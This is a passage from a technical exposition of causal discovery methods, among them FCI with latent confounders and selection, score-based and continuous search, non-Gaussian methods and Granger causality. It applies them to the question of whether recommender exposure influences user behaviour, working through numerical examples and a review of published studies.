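Fast Causal Inference, or FCI, drops the assumption of causal sufficiency. It also allows for selection, where who appears in the data depends on the variables under study. As *Scalable Causal Structure Learning* describes, FCI begins like PC by removing edges and marking colliders, then searches for more edges to remove and marks the colliders again. When there are no latent confounders, if any set of recorded variables makes two variables independent, some set of their immediate neighbours does too. Latent confounders can make it necessary to include variables further away, which is why FCI needs the second search. It then applies a longer list of rules than PC does to work out as many of the remaining edge ends as it can.

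The output is a partial ancestral graph, in which each end of an edge has one of three marks. An arrowhead at a variable means that variable does not affect the one at the other end. A tail, which is a plain line end, means it does. A circle means the tests can't determine whether it does. According to *Local Causal Structure Learning in the Presence of Latent Variables* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an edge end gets a tail or an arrowhead only if every graph with the same independences has that mark there, and gets a circle otherwise.

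If the analyst can rule out selection, the edges between exposure and behaviour have these meanings:

| Edge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X → Y | Exposure affects behaviour, and a latent confounder may affect both |
| X ↔ Y | Neither affects the other, and a latent confounder affects both |
| X o→ Y | Behaviour does not affect exposure, but exposure may or may not affect behaviour |
| X o–o Y | The tests settle neither direction |

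An arrow here has a weaker meaning than in an ordinary causal graph. *Expert-Aided Causal Discovery of Ancestral Graphs* (2023) points out that the effect may run through other variables and that a latent confounder may also contribute to the association. An edge of any kind means only that no set of recorded variables makes the pair independent.

Selection changes the meaning of two of the marks. According to *Complete Causal Identification from Ancestral Graphs under Selection Bias* (Chen and Mooij, 2026), an arrowhead at a variable also means that the variable does not affect who enters the data. A tail at a variable means that the variable affects the one at the other end of the edge, or who enters the data, or both. An edge with two tails can arise only through selection.

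### FCI on the two worlds

If the log contains only exposure X and behaviour Y, the only test available is whether the two are independent. They are dependent in both worlds, so FCI returns X o–o Y for both. Behaviour comes later and cannot have affected exposure, so the analyst can put an arrowhead at Y, giving X o→ Y. The remaining circle at X leaves open whether exposure influenced behaviour. With the same time order, PC would return X → Y in both worlds, because it assumes causal sufficiency.

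Adding Z allows more tests. The variables follow normal distributions, so Z and Y are independent given X exactly when their partial covariance is zero:

cov(Z, Y | X) = cov(Z, Y) − cov(Z, X) × cov(X, Y) / var(X)

In the similarity world, the flag is unrelated to behaviour, so cov(Z, Y) = 0. The partial covariance is 0 − 1 × 1 / 2 = −0.5. Taste and the flag add up to exposure, so among users with the same exposure, those with a higher flag value have a weaker taste for the content and show less of the behaviour. FCI therefore marks X as a collider, and the arrowhead at X on its edge with Y means that exposure does not affect behaviour. With the time order, the edge becomes X ↔ Y.

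The influence world has the reverse pattern. The flag raises exposure and exposure raises behaviour, so cov(Z, Y) = 0.5, but the partial covariance given X is 0.5 − 1 × 1 / 2 = 0. FCI therefore removes the edge between Z and Y and treats X as a non-collider. A chain from Y through X to Z, or a fork from X to both, would give the same pattern, so without further information every mark stays a circle. But exposure cannot have affected a random number that the system drew beforehand. If selection is absent, this puts an arrowhead at X on its edge with Z, and the edge between X and Y must then point from X to Y. A latent confounder of exposure and behaviour would have made Z and Y dependent given X, so the tests rule one out, and the regression slope of 0.5 is the true effect.

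A real system could easily have both mechanisms. Let Y = 0.5X + U + noise, where the noise has variance 1. Then cov(Z, Y) is 0.5 and cov(X, Y) is 2, which makes the partial covariance −0.5.

| | cov(Z, Y) | cov(Z, Y given X) | FCI's edge, with time order and no selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity world | 0 | −0.5 | X ↔ Y |
| Influence world | 0.5 | 0 | X → Y, unconfounded |
| Both mechanisms | 0.5 | −0.5 | X o→ Y |

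Here every pair of variables is dependent whatever the analyst conditions on, so FCI removes no edges and cannot resolve the one between X and Y, even though exposure has the same effect as in the influence world. This is because substituting X = U + Z into the equation for Y gives Y = 0.5Z + 1.5U + noise, which could also describe a system whose exposures do nothing. For example, the app might send a notification with every random pick, and the notifications might prompt the searches. The analyst can still use the flag to estimate the size of the effect by assuming that the flag affects behaviour only through exposure, but that assumption comes from knowing how the app works, not from an independence test.

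### Visible edges

In the influence world, FCI could rule out confounding because Z has an edge pointing into exposure and no edge to behaviour. Chen and Mooij credit Zhang (2008), in *Causal Reasoning with Ancestral Graphs*, with recognising the importance of this condition. An arrow from X to Y is visible if some variable with no edge to Y has an edge pointing into X. The variable may instead connect to X through a chain of colliders, provided the last edge points into X and every collider in the chain has an arrow to Y.

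According to *Complete Graphical Characterization and Construction of Adjustment Sets in Markov Equivalence Classes* (2016), a visible arrow from X to Y means that no latent confounder lies between them. Confounding can "hide" behind an arrow that is not visible, as Mooij and Claassen (2020) put it in *Constraint-Based Causal Discovery using Partial Ancestral Graphs in the presence of Cycles*. Their result also covers systems with feedback loops, which makes it useful for logs of weekly totals, where a user's clicks and the system's recommendations can affect each other many times during the week that one row covers.

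The outside variable doesn't have to be random or even a cause of exposure, since an edge between the two with arrowheads at both ends is enough. But it must be independent of behaviour once the analyst conditions on the right recorded variables, and few columns in an ordinary log are likely to meet that requirement. A user's viewing history, followed accounts, country and device can all affect what a recommender shows, but they also indicate the user's taste, so they will usually predict behaviour even among people with the same exposure. The hour of the day affects both what is on offer and what people feel like doing.

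A flag makes a visible edge from exposure to behaviour possible but does not guarantee one. Such an edge can appear only if the recorded variables account for all the confounding between the two, and personalisation creates confounding by design. When both mechanisms operate, the flag Z points into exposure but still has an edge to behaviour Y, because conditioning on exposure makes Z informative about taste. If the log also held every ranking input that carries information about taste, conditioning on exposure and those inputs could separate Z from Y. Otherwise, FCI is most likely to give a clear answer about influence where the system personalises least.

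### Effects that cancel

These results also depend on faithfulness. Suppose exposure reduces behaviour, so that Y = −0.5X + U + noise. The covariance of X and Y is then −0.5 × 2 + 1 = 0, and a log would show no relation between exposure and behaviour. FCI would remove the edge, although each unit of exposure lowers behaviour by half a unit.

The usual defence is that such a cancellation would be a remarkable coincidence. *Latent Variable Causal Discovery under Selection Bias* (Dai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar assumption for its own method, excluding coincidences that occur only for a set of parameter values with measure zero. Parameter values picked at random would have no chance of falling in that set. But engineers choose some of a platform's parameters, and may do so to keep an outcome steady. A thermostat makes the furnace work harder on cold days, so the indoor temperature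 hardly varies and has almost no correlation with the furnace's output. Someone who saw only those two readings might conclude that the furnace doesn't heat the house.

An app could do the same with engagement. Let U be how much more than usual a user would watch today, X the number of break reminders relative to the average, and −0.5 the effect of each reminder on viewing. If the app can predict U and sets X = 2U, the reminders cancel the extra viewing exactly, leaving only noise that is uncorrelated with the reminders. An engineer trying to keep viewing as steady as possible would choose the same rule. Adding a little random variation to the number of reminders, with variance 0.01, would make the covariance between reminders and viewing −0.005. If the noise in viewing has variance 1, an analyst would need more than a million users to detect that reliably.

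Most recommenders are designed to raise engagement rather than hold it steady, so this is probably a greater danger for break reminders, notification limits and discounts for customers who seem about to leave. The flag can also reveal a cancellation. In the example with Y = −0.5X + U + noise, the flag Z is correlated with both X and Y, which are independent of each other until the analyst conditions on Z. FCI would therefore mark Z as a collider, which would mean that neither exposure nor behaviour is an effect of the flag. An analyst who knows that the system drew Z at random and used it to set exposure would recognise the error.

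Faithfulness can also fail without cancellation, through a lack of overlap, as when an app shows a football clip to every fan and to nobody else. Exposure then doesn't vary among fans or among non-fans, so it is independent of searches given fandom, and FCI removes the edge between exposure and searches however strong the clip's effect is. The adjustment formula also fails on such a log, but the analyst can see that it fails, whereas the missing edge looks like evidence that the clip has no direct effect on searches.

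### Weak tests and dependent users

In practice, FCI runs its tests on samples, so it can miss a weak dependence. *Causal discovery methods in psychological research* warns that a single incorrect test can affect the whole graph PC produces. FCI has the same weakness because its later steps build on its earlier ones.

In the influence world, an error of this kind can reverse the answer. Platforms, including Kuaishou in the KuaiRand log, usually add much less random variation than the running example does. If the flag contributes a tenth as much to exposure, so that X = U + 0.1Z, its correlation with behaviour falls from 0.35 to 0.04. An analyst then needs about 5,500 users, instead of about 60, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the correlation at the usual 5 percent level.

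With 1,000 users, the test would detect the flag's relation to exposure nearly 90% of the time but miss its relation to behaviour almost 80% of the time. After such a miss, FCI would remove the edge between Z and Y in its first round, before conditioning on exposure. It would then treat exposure as a collider and return X ↔ Y, the graph of the similarity world. An analyst might read this as evidence that the recommendations had no effect, when the experiment was too small to detect one.

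More data will eventually correct the error in any one world that satisfies faithfulness, but no sample size is large enough for all such worlds. Take Y = bX + U + noise with b = −0.49, close to the value at which the effects cancel. The correlation between exposure and behaviour is about 0.012, and a test on 10,000 users will miss it about four times in five. A test on a million users would detect it, but if b were −0.499, even that test would miss the correlation about four times in five. The effect of exposure is large in both cases. Statisticians call such a method consistent but not uniformly consistent. Its error rate goes to zero as the data grow, but an analyst who doesn't know how close the effects are to cancelling cannot bound the error rate at any given sample size.

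Standard tests also treat each user as an independent observation. *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* lists independent sampling among the conditions for PC's consistency, and users who share a feed, a fashion or a circle of friends violate that condition. Suppose 10,000 users belong to 100 groups of 100, and group membership explains 30 percent of the variance in both exposure and some unrelated behaviour. The true standard error of the correlation is then about three times what an ordinary test assumes. A test with a nominal false positive rate of 5 percent will find a dependence that doesn't exist about half the time.

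Tests of the flag against behaviour avoid this problem if the system draws a separate random number for each user, because users in the same group are then no more likely to share a flag value than users in different groups. The problem remains if one user's exposure changes what another user does. Versions of FCI for relational data account for such connections between users.

### People who leave the log

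A platform may delete the records of people who close their accounts, and an analyst studying users over a year may keep only those active throughout. Suppose a flag gives half of users an 80 percent chance of seeing a cooking clip in May, and the rest have a 20 percent chance. In June, half of users search for recipes, whether or not they saw the clip. Half of those who neither saw the clip nor searched then close their accounts, and the platform deletes their records.

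| Remaining users | Share who searched |
|---|---|
| Saw the clip | 50% |
| Did not see the clip | 67% |
| High-chance flag | 53% |
| Low-chance flag | 63% |

The clip appears to discourage searching, although it had no effect. Randomisation did not prevent this bias, which arose after the flag had influenced who saw the clip. Among the remaining users, the flag and searches are related overall, but they are independent both among those who saw the clip and among those who didn't. This is the same pattern as in the influence world, where FCI found an unconfounded effect.

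That conclusion assumed no selection. Time order shows that exposure did not affect the flag. But an arrowhead at exposure would also mean that exposure did not affect who remained, and here it did. Versteeg, Zhang and Mooij (2022), in *Local Constraint-Based Causal Discovery under Selection Bias*, showed by a computer search of the possible graphs that, with selection, no pattern of independences among three variables can establish that one causes another, even if the analyst knows that one of the three comes from outside the system.

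A finding of no effect is more secure. If the flag and behaviour are independent but become dependent after conditioning on exposure, then exposure affects neither of them, nor does it affect who stays. This inference holds under selection as long as faithfulness does. So in a selected log, the similarity world's result still implies that exposure doesn't affect behaviour, but the influence world's result no longer implies that it does. With a weak flag, the influence world's result is the more reliable one, because a missed dependence can produce the similarity world's result.

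Versteeg and colleagues proved that a fourth variable can restore the positive finding when the variables form an extended Y-structure, as they do in the four-variable log from the PC example. Among the users who remain, past viewing and the flag must be independent, but dependent given exposure. The flag and searches must be dependent, but independent given exposure. If these conditions hold, exposure affects searches, the effect is unconfounded, and exposure does not affect who stays.

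Comparing past viewing with the flag detects the selection. A random flag is unrelated to past viewing among all users, but if both affect exposure and exposure affects who stays, they will become related among those who remain. Experimenters make the same check when people drop out of a trial by comparing the groups' characteristics from before it began.

Versteeg and colleagues tested the idea on 200 simulated models, using a graph built to contain both a true Y-structure and a case that would mislead a three-variable method. Without selection, the three-variable method made 202 causal claims, of which 2 were false. With selection, it made 794, of which 595 were false. A stricter Y-structure method made 198 claims without selection, all true, and 200 with selection, of which 2 were false. Because the researchers included the misleading case on purpose, these figures show how badly selection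 can mislead a method but don't measure how often it does. Results on real yeast gene data were less clear. Invariant causal prediction, a rival method that made many false claims in the simulation, did best in one of two tests, while the extended Y-structure method did better over much of the range in the other.

### What recent methods add

Versteeg and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had a systematic way to read causes from FCI's output under selection, and Chen and Mooij have since supplied one. For any two variables in the graph, their criteria determine whether an effect of one on the other is absent from every compatible causal model, and whether confounding is. If a criterion fails, at least one compatible model contains the corresponding effect or confounding. They also give an algorithm that either returns a formula for the size of an effect or reports failure. When FCI's output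 comes from observational data alone, failure means that no formula can identify the effect from that graph.

The formula applies to the selected population. On a platform, this could be the people who kept their accounts, and the effect on them may differ from the effect on everyone who once had one. If a feed upset some users so much that they left, an estimate for the remaining users could be correct and still leave out most of the harm. Chen and Mooij give extra conditions under which the result extends to the whole population, but these conditions restrict how selection works.

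Li and colleagues reduce the computation needed when an analyst cares about only one behaviour in a log with hundreds of columns. FCI would search for the whole graph, whereas their method starts from the variables that carry all the recorded information about that behaviour and expands only as far as necessary. With perfect independence tests, it identifies the same direct causes and effects of the behaviour as a search of the whole graph would, while allowing for latent variables and selection. It cannot resolve an edge that FCI would leave undecided even with unlimited data.

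FCI already extracts everything that independence tests can reveal, as Dai and colleagues note, so going further requires stronger assumptions or experiments. They assume that the variables followed a linear model with normal noise before selection, and that selection depends on weighted sums of those variables. Their method then uses patterns in the covariances that independence tests miss. For instance, if a single latent taste causes four behaviours, then σ₁₃σ₂₄ = σ₁₄σ₂₃, where σᵢⱼ is the covariance of behaviours i and j.

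Dai and colleagues found that selection can produce the same covariance pattern as a single latent factor. When they generated four independent variables and kept only the cases whose weighted sum fell within a certain range, the covariances satisfied the same equation. Someone relying on this check alone could therefore mistake four unrelated habits for signs of one underlying taste. Dai and colleagues also show that a model with a single latent factor can still be identifiable under selection. But a linear model with normal noise may describe clicks and purchases poorly, because they are counts and often mostly zeros.

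In *Statistical Inference for Causal Discovery under Selection and Latent Variables*, Hou, Park and Li (2026) use experiments on cells in which researchers alter one gene at a time. They prove that intervening separately on every recorded variable of interest is enough to determine every edge mark, even with latent variables and selection, and that in the worst case no smaller set of interventions is enough. Their procedure also limits the spread of errors by testing in two stages, with no test depending on the results of others in the same stage. For 10 variables, it needs at most 250 tests.

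A platform cannot fully meet this condition. It can randomise what it shows, but it can only nudge people to search, buy or stay, and a nudge may affect several of these at once. The condition concerns the whole graph, but estimating influence requires only the edge from exposure to behaviour, which randomising exposure tests directly.

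## Likelihood-based discovery: scoring graphs by how well they fit

PC and FCI build on one test after another, so a single missed dependence can change the rest of the graph. Score-based methods compare whole graphs instead. They fit each candidate to the log, calculate how probable the fitted model makes the data, and subtract a penalty for complexity. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, which Larsen, Ekstrøm and Petersen (2025), in *Score-Based Causal Discovery with Temporal Background Information*, write as

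BIC = log p(D | θ̂, G) − (k / 2) log n

Here D is the data, G the graph, θ̂ the parameter values that fit best, k the number of parameters and n the number of observations. Higher scores are better. Without the penalty, the graph with the most arrows would always score highest, because an extra arrow never makes the fit worse. In the running example, exposure X and behaviour Y have a correlation of 0.5. With 1,000 users, an arrow between them adds about 144 to the log-likelihood and 3.5 to the penalty, so the graph with the arrow has a higher BIC score.

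Scoring every graph soon becomes impossible, since ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ graphs without loops. Greedy equivalence search, or GES, starts with no arrows and repeatedly makes the addition that raises the score most. When no addition helps, it deletes arrows in the same way. Under causal sufficiency and faithfulness, GES finds the right Markov equivalence class with unlimited data and a suitable score. Nazaret and Blei (2025), in *Extremely Greedy Equivalence Search*, tested it on simulated networks with 10,000 observations each. It returned too many arrows, and the true graph scored higher than the graph it found. Their version makes any deletion that raises the score before considering additions, and it came closer to the true graph.

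*Less Greedy Equivalence Search* (2025) notes that BIC gives Markov equivalent graphs, such as a chain and a fork with the same middle variable, the same score if the relationships are linear with normal noise or if all the variables are categorical. In these models, scoring uses the same evidence as independence tests but weighs it differently, so it cannot choose between graphs that the tests cannot tell apart.

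### The two worlds score the same

X and Y have the same joint normal distribution in the similarity world and the influence world, so any log of X and Y has the same likelihood in both, regardless of how many users it covers. The graphs X → Y and Y → X also score equally. Once time order rules out Y → X, a score-based method that assumes causal sufficiency returns X → Y in both worlds, as PC did.

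An analyst could add latent taste as another candidate, X ← U → Y. This graph fits as well as X → Y but has four parameters (two effects and two noise variances) instead of three. With a million users, the influence graph's BIC score would be better by 6.9 points in both worlds, entirely because of the penalty for the fourth parameter, which the data cannot determine. If the analyst counts only as many parameters as the data can determine, the two graphs tie.

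The exploration flag Z breaks the tie, but it can also lead a method that ignores latent causes to the wrong graph. Larsen and colleagues build time order into GES by giving a score of minus infinity to any graph in which a later variable affects an earlier one. They assume there are no latent confounders, in which case, with enough data, time order affects only the directions of arrows. When taste is latent, time order can also add false arrows. In the similarity world, taste U equals X − Z, so Y = U + noise can be rewritten as Y = X − Z + noise. The best-scoring graph that respects time order therefore has an arrow from exposure X to behaviour Y with an effect of 1, and an arrow from Z to Y with an effect of −1.

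| | True effect of exposure | Effect in the best-scoring graph |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity world | 0 | 1 |
| Influence world | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both mechanisms | 0.5 | 1.5 |

A plain regression of Y on X gave 0.5 in the similarity world, so including the flag made the estimate worse. Holding the flag fixed removes the random part of exposure and leaves only the part that comes from taste. An analyst who knows that the flag cannot affect behaviour directly should read the arrow from Z to Y as a sign of a missing common cause.

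*How Does Bayesian Causal Discovery Fail?* (2026) derives the condition under which adding an arrow improves a likelihood-based score. The condition depends on the partial correlation between the two variables given the target's other causes, and confounding can produce such a correlation as easily as influence can. The correlation needed shrinks as the log grows, so weaker confounding is enough to add an arrow. In a linear model, BIC favors adding an arrow when the partial correlation is above about 0.03 with 10,000 users, or 0.0034 with 1.2 million.

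### Continuous search and the choice of units

Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *DAGs with NO TEARS*, replaced the arrow-by-arrow search with one that adjusts all the arrows at once. Let A be a matrix with a row and a column for each of the d variables, in which each entry is the strength of the arrow from the row's variable to the column's. If no entry is negative, the graph has no loops exactly when

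tr(exp(A)) − d = 0

The matrix exponential exp(A) is the sum I + A + A²/2! + A³/3! + …, and the trace, tr, sums the diagonal entries. A² has a non-zero diagonal entry if we can follow the arrows from a variable and return to it in two steps, A³ if we can do so in three, and so on. The identity matrix I contributes d, so anything left after subtracting d comes from loops. For example, arrows of strength 1 from exposure to behaviour and back give 1.09, and deleting either arrow gives 0. With negative entries, the contributions of different loops could cancel, so Zheng and colleagues square the effects before applying the formula. The expression changes smoothly with the strength of each arrow, so ordinary optimisation software can look for a graph that fits well while pushing the expression towards zero.

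Their method, NOTEARS, measures fit by squared prediction error, which depends on the units. With two variables, it points the arrow from the one with the lower variance to the one with the higher, as Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) show in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* In the running example the variances are equal, so both directions fit equally well. Suppose one unit of X stands for ten clips. If the analyst counts single clips instead, the variance of X becomes 200. The total error is then 201.5 for X → Y and 152 for Y → X, so behaviour appears to cause exposure. If the analyst counts in hundreds of clips, the errors are 1.5 and 2.0, and exposure appears to cause behaviour. Time order would prevent this mistake unless X and Y are totals for the same week.

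In *Unsuitability of NOTEARS for Causal Graph Discovery*, Kaiser and Sipos (2021) also found that rescaling could greatly alter the graph. Reisach and colleagues suspect that simulated benchmarks had hidden the problem, because variance in them tends to increase from causes to effects. On these benchmarks, a simple method that sorts the variables by variance and then runs regressions did about as well as the continuous methods. The continuous methods failed when the researchers gave every variable the same variance.

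Ng, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *Structure Learning with Continuous Optimization*, dispute part of this explanation. In one of their examples, the variances increase in exactly the causal order, yet NOTEARS still returns the wrong graph. They attribute such failures to the method's assumption that all noise terms have equal variance, which rescaling usually breaks, and to searches that get stuck. GOLEM-NV, a continuous method that allows unequal noise variances, made about 120 errors on networks of 50 variables with a million observations. An empty graph would have had 50 errors, and PC made fewer than two. Under either explanation, these methods are poorly suited to interaction logs, which mix clicks, minutes and purchases, because there is no reason to expect the noise in those measures to have equal variance.

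*Nonasymptotic causal structure learning in generalized linear DAGs with continuous optimization* (2026) gives conditions under which the best-scoring solution is identifiable, along with finite-sample guarantees. That solution can still be hard to find. *Efficient Differentiable Causal Discovery via Reliable Super-Structure Learning* (2026) reports that continuous methods often have difficulty converging to meaningful solutions on large problems.

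Recommender researchers have still adopted the approach. In *CausalRec*, Hou, Yang and colleagues (2025) build on NOTEARS to learn which of a user's past choices caused later ones. They argue that the equal-variance assumption holds because of layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales the numbers inside a neural network. But this rescaling gives no reason to think that the unexplained parts of people's choices have equal variance.

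### What the shape of the noise can reveal

The two worlds score the same because every variable in them is normally distributed. Suppose instead that taste U and the flag Z are coin flips, each worth 1 or −1. Their variances are still 1, so the variances and covariance of X and Y and the regression slope stay the same. Exposure can now only be −2, 0 or 2. In the similarity world, an exposure of 2 means the user likes the content, −2 means they don't, and 0 gives no information about taste. Behaviour is therefore harder to predict when exposure is 0.

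| Variance of behaviour around the regression line | X = −2 | X = 0 | X = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity world | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Influence world | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Data on X and Y alone are now enough to distinguish these two worlds. The linear non-Gaussian acyclic model, or LiNGAM, uses the same principle. If an effect is linear and unconfounded, the residual from regressing the effect on its cause is independent of the cause. If the regression runs in the wrong direction, or there is a latent confounder, the residual is uncorrelated with the supposed cause but generally not independent of it. As Reisach and colleagues recount, this makes the whole graph identifiable if the noise is non-normal and there are no latent confounders. Additive-noise models achieve a similar result when relationships are nonlinear, even with normal noise.

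These methods work only if the score assumes the right noise distribution. According to *Identifying Causal Direction via Dense Functional Classes* (2025), scoring a linear model as if its noise were normal identifies only the equivalence class, even if the real noise is not normal. Wrongly assuming normal noise can cause worse errors when the model fits flexible curves. Schultheiss and Bühlmann (2022) urge great care with this combination in *On the pitfalls of Gaussian likelihood scoring for causal discovery*, and *Causal Discovery with Score Matching on Additive Models with Arbitrary Noise* (2023) gives an example in which the wrong direction gets the higher likelihood.

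The assumptions about form can also fail when exposure affects some users more than others. Behaviour then varies more at the extremes of exposure than in the middle, so the remainder depends on exposure even without confounding. An analyst who expects the same effect for everyone could mistake this dependence for a latent cause.

A latent confounder makes the noise much less informative. With both mechanisms at work, Y = 0.5X + U + noise, or equivalently Y = 0.5Z + 1.5U + noise. Given enough non-normal data, an analyst who sees only X and Y can discover that exposure has two hidden sources, one that adds 0.5 to behaviour per unit and one that adds 1.5. But the analyst can't tell from the data which source is the system's random variation and which is taste. The effect of exposure is 0.5 if the system's variation is the first source and 1.5 if it is the second.

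Hoyer, Shimizu and Kerminen showed in *Estimation of linear, non-gaussian causal models* that latent confounders leave a finite set of models of this kind. Two candidate effects are much better than the continuous range that normally distributed data allowed, but they may have opposite signs. If each unit of exposure lowers behaviour by 0.5 and each unit of taste raises it by 1, the candidates are −0.5 and 0.5.

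Recording the flag is not enough to identify the effect of exposure on behaviour. Tramontano, Kivva and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Effect Identification in LiNGAM Models with Latent Confounders*, analyse a graph like the running example, in which a variable such as the flag affects exposure, and a latent cause affects both exposure and behaviour. The effect is not identified unless the analyst already knows that the flag affects behaviour only through exposure, knowledge that FCI also required.

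A more modest aim is to learn whether exposure has any effect. In *Identification of Causal Direction under an Arbitrary Number of Latent Confounders*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) prove that this can be determined from linear non-normal data with any number of latent confounders. Their method checks whether exposure's own noise is present in the distribution of behaviour. It uses cumulants, which extend variance to finer features of a distribution's shape. One confounder requires fifth-order cumulants and two require seventh-order ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that estimates of these have a large variance. A user's taste probably has many more than two dimensions, which would require even higher orders.

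### A graph from random videos

Cavenaghi, Stella and Zanker (2024), in *Causal Discovery in Recommender Systems*, applied a score-based search to KuaiRand, the Kuaishou log with randomly inserted videos. They used only the 1,186,059 random exposures of the log's 27,285 users. They dropped the encrypted user features because they could not apply prior knowledge to columns whose meaning they did not know. They converted the remaining features to categories.

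They then sorted the variables into five ordered tiers: user features, the tab of the app, video features, video statistics, and feedback such as likes. A variable could affect only others in its own tier or a later one. Their hill-climbing search adds, deletes or reverses one arrow at a time until no such change improves BIC. They learned 100 graphs and kept the arrows that appeared in at least 90 of them. They do not explain how the runs differed, and agreement between runs could not reveal a bias that affects them all.

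In the final graph, duration and upload type are the only video features that affect feedback, and the user features seem to affect only whether someone marks a video as hated. Cavenaghi and colleagues conclude that, according to this model, recommendations should consider only those two video features.

Random insertion makes the arrows from video features more credible than they would be in an ordinary log. The ranker did not match the inserted videos to users' tastes, so such matching cannot explain an arrow from duration to feedback. But Kuaishou randomised whole videos, not their durations, so long videos may share other qualities, such as more experienced creators, that actually cause the feedback.

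The missing arrows are harder to trust. Suppose half of users prefer cooking and half prefer football, and everyone clicks on 30 percent of videos about their favourite topic and 10 percent of the others. Overall, users click on 20 percent of the videos about each topic. A log that doesn't record users' preferences shows no relation between topic and clicks, although topic matters to every user and a recommender that ignored topic would do worse. Cavenaghi and colleagues acknowledge that the features they could use describe little about users beyond their activity on the platform.

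The graph also cannot show how Kuaishou's deployed ranker affects users. Measuring that effect requires comparing the ranker's choices with some alternative, but a random rule chose every video in these data. The feedback also covers only the inserted video, while the ranker's influence includes its effect on what users seek out later.

The version of KuaiRand that Cavenaghi and colleagues used also contains 1,436,609 ordinary recommendations. Adding them would supply the missing side of the comparison but also bring back confounding by taste. Selection is also a concern. Gao and colleagues started with over 200,000 users and removed those with fewer than ten random exposures, which favours heavy users of the app. If the ranker affects how much people use the app, it also affects who is in the data.

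### Dividing the credit between recommender and user

Xu and colleagues, whose shopping example showed that a click may not reveal influence, built a method that tries to divide the credit. A hidden indicator R is 1 if the recommender changed the customer's mind, and 0 if the next item came from what they call the causal mechanism, meaning the customer's own reasons. Let f be the probability of the next item under the customer's own mechanism, g its probability under the recommender's, and r the probability that R is 1, all given the customer's history. The likelihood of the next item is then a mixture:

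P(next item | history) = (1 − r) f + r g

To fit the model, Xu and colleagues maximise a related quantity, (1 − r) log f + r log g, averaged over random draws of the graph. The graph connects product types, and an arrow from televisions to cables means buying a television leads people to want a cable. A small neural network calculates f from the arrows, and another, trained on the sequences, approximates the recommender if its policy is unknown. The acyclicity constraint keeps the graph free of loops.

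Purchases alone cannot determine this split. Suppose 20 percent of people who buy a television buy a cable next, and r is 0.5. The probability of buying a cable could be 30 percent from customers' own reasons and 10 percent from the recommender, or the other way round. Other values of r could also fit, and if both probabilities are 20 percent, any r fits.

Xu and colleagues define r as the probability that no item in the customer's history has an arrow to the next item. If a customer has bought a television and a lamp, and the model gives the arrows from these items to cables probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, then r is 0.2 × 0.9, or 18 percent.

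Under this rule, the split between customer and recommender comes from the form of the model, which attributes a purchase to the customer whenever the graph can explain it. If a site persuades people to buy cables by showing them to everyone who buys a television, the method can draw an arrow from televisions to cables and attribute those sales to the customers' own reasons. The rule also makes r depend on the length of the history. If every possible arrow has a probability of 0.1, r is 90 percent after one item and 23 percent after fourteen, although the recommender has not changed.

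The experiments do not test the split directly. On real data, Xu and colleagues predicted the type of the next product from 660,159 interactions by 28,386 Amazon customers and 846,382 by 21,954 Walmart customers. Their method ranked the right type first, ahead of 100 randomly chosen alternatives, 26.1 percent of the time on Amazon and 26.8 percent on Walmart. The best rival methods scored 17.0 and 24.5 percent. But a model can predict the next purchase well and still be wrong about why the customer made it.

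They also simulated 10,000 users with 15 interactions each. The recommender changed a user's mind with probability 0.3, in which case the user clicked one of ten recommended items at random. Otherwise, the user chose the item that the true causal mechanism made most likely. The table shows how many arrows each method missed, added or reversed.

| | 50 product types | 100 product types |
|---|---|---|
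| Xu and colleagues' method | 52.6 | 158.1 |
| The same without the recommender's part | 61.2 | 352.6 |
| NOTEARS | 97.3 | 198.4 |
| SDI, a method for unknown interventions | 135.6 | 496.8 |

Modelling the recommender clearly helped, but an empty graph would have made fewer errors than any of these methods, because the true graphs had so few arrows. They kept each possible arrow with a probability of only 0.01, which implies about 12 to 25 arrows among 50 product types and 50 to 99 among 100. Xu and colleagues do not report how close the method's estimate of r came to the true 30 percent, which would have been the most direct test of whether the method can detect influence.

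They justify the method by assuming invariance, meaning that the probability of an effect given its causes stays the same when something changes how the causes arise. Here, a new recommender would change g but not f. This assumption could be more useful with data from two known recommenders than with a single log. Suppose g for cables is 30 percent under the old recommender and 10 percent under the new one, and the share of television buyers who buy a cable next falls from 20 to 16 percent. If f and r stayed the same, r must be the drop in that share divided by the drop in g (0.04 / 0.20), or 20 percent, and f must be 17.5 percent.

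In this case the data would identify the split, but only if both recommenders are equally persuasive and earlier recommendations have not changed what customers want. The timing of the switch also matters, because if the site introduced the new recommender just after Christmas, demand for cables might have fallen anyway.

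## What the order of events adds

The methods described so far used time mainly to rule out arrows from later variables to earlier ones. That does not show whether an exposure affected later behaviour or something earlier affected both. But most logs hold long sequences of exposures and actions for each user, which allow a more demanding test than comparing one exposure with one later action.

### Prediction as a test of cause

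The economist Clive Granger proposed such a test in 1969. One series Granger-causes a second if the second can be predicted more accurately from both their pasts than from its own past alone. Suppose an analyst predicts each user's recipe searches this week from all their earlier searches. If adding the cooking clips the user was shown last week makes the predictions more accurate, exposure Granger-causes searching. With more than two series, the prediction uses the pasts of all of them. *Learning Granger Causality under Latent Confounding via Intervention-Induced Heterogeneity* (2025) defines one series as non-causal for a second if changing only the first's past never changes the prediction of the second.

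Using past searches, as well as past clips, to predict later searches removes one false sign of influence. If the ranker shows cooking clips to people who have just searched for recipes, and searches come in streaks, clips will precede searches without causing them. Once the prediction includes the earlier searches, the clips do not improve it. But past behaviour is an imperfect measure of taste, so adjusting for it did not remove homophily in the example of the two friends on the bridge.

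Suppose exposure has no effect on behaviour. Each week, a user's exposure and behaviour both equal their taste plus independent noise, and taste and both noises have variance 1. Predicting next week's behaviour from this week's behaviour leaves an error variance of 1.5. Adding this week's exposure lowers it to 1.33, and the regression gives exposure a coefficient of one third, because exposure is a second noisy measure of the same taste.

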